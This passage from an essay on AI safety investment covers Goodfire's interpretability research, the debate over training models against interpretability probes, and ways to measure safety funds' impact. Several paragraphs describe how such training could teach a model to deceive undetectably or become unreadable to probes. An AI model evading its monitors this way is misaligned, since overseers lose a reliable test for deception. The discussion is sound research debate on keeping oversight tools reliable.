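Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. The refusal is a good sign about Goodfire's purpose if "valuable" meant useful for safety, but if it meant worth more money, the founders and investors may simply have hoped for a higher price.

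### The dispute over Goodfire's research

Goodfire's commercial plans led to a public argument in February 2026, when its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed using interpretability to control what a model learns. In the essay's example, a model is trained on text in which a model solves simple maths problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on this text makes the model better at maths but also more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the effect of each piece of text into labelled parts, so that its researchers can keep the improvement in maths without the pirate speech.

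The method could make models safer. Training data teaches models many things by accident, and some of these make a model behave badly in situations that seem unrelated. Goodfire hopes that a second AI model, guided by written principles, will one day check what the model in training learns from every example and reject what is harmful.

Critics fear that training models on the readings of the tools used to inspect them will ruin those tools. Satya Benson raised the problem in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, where he called the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". Suppose researchers have a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal numbers and flags signs of deception. If they train the model until the warnings stop, it may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. The probe gives the same reading in both cases, so the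 researchers can no longer use it to test for deception.

Goodfire agreed that simple versions of the technique fail in this way. In its own work on reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so training could change the model's answers but not the copy that the probe was reading. The method kept working through billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of training, and afterwards the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

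The company also suggested using one group of interpretability tools for training and keeping different, more thorough ones for the final test. It admitted that this was hypothetical and needed extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading developer's model. The most successful tools all share an assumption about how models store information, so training that defeated one might weaken others too.

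The hallucination result is encouraging but covers an easier problem than detecting a model's hidden aims. Researchers can check a false statement against the facts, even if the probe misses it. They have no comparable check for hidden aims, which is where they would most need a test that was not used in training.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He pointed out that all training rewards some imperfect sign of good behaviour, and saw no basic reason to allow this for a model's answers but not its internals. He was more worried about methods that keep updating the probe during training, because the model might learn to become unreadable to any probe. He also doubted that interpretability was reliable enough yet to be the final safety test. He didn't know whether using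 these methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, so he wanted people to study them.

Others replied that AI laboratories wouldn't wait for the answer and would probably use any method that made models better, unless somebody had already shown that it hid bad behaviour. Nanda thought the technical difficulty of changing a laboratory's training system would delay this, but one commenter estimated that the programming would take a few days.

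One participant asked how investors who valued Goodfire at more than $1.2 billion expected to make money if the company didn't help train the most advanced models. Nanda thought selling that help would be a bad business because there were only about five possible customers, and each could develop the method itself instead of paying more than perhaps $25 million for it. He expected better sales to companies that adapt freely available models, and said Goodfire had already found customers for its scientific work.

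Nine months later Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI, where its main task is to help monitor, debug and align training runs. This puts Goodfire close to the kind of customer its critics had in mind, although finding faults during training is safety work, and the agreement doesn't mean Goodfire will train OpenAI's models against its own probes. Goodfire's *Our Series B* also lists "interpretable training pipelines" among the main uses of its platform. Goodfire would face a harder choice if a leading laboratory offered it a lot of money for a training method before it knew how to keep its tests reliable.

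The research seems worth doing, because developers need better ways to control what models learn and someone has to find out which methods damage the tests. The danger is selling a method too early. Goodfire's public benefit charter would allow its directors to refuse such a sale without requiring them to.

### Measures of safety impact

Ralston's article doesn't propose a way to measure whether SAIF's companies make AI safer. Halcyon's public figures are the number of organisations it has helped and the amount of money they have raised. The partnership agreements of Juniper, SAIF and Halcyon are private, so it is unclear whether any of them gives its investors another measure or ties its managers' pay to one.

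Adekoya found that few large venture firms have explicit public policies on AI safety, so safety funds have few examples to follow. Adekoya suggested linking funding to safety milestones or adding independent oversight. For example, a fund could promise a startup a second investment if the startup's tool found at least 80 of 100 faults that an outside laboratory had planted in a set of AI models.

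Testing can show whether a safety product works, but measuring how much it reduces risk is harder. A fund could count the serious faults that its companies find and developers then fix, but this count would be highest when AI models had the most faults. When several funds back the same company, each could also claim credit for the same fix. If a product prevented a catastrophe, the fund might have no event to count.

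Fund managers' pay could still depend partly on safety. If a fund made a $10 million profit, its managers would normally receive $2 million. The limited partners could hold back half of that until an independent reviewer decided that the portfolio had met its safety goals. Some impact funds in other fields already tie part of their managers' profit share to social results. A very small AI safety fund might not be able to afford a thorough review, but it could cheaply publish a page on each company that lists the risk its product is meant to reduce, any evidence that it works, and whether other investors would have filled the round anyway.
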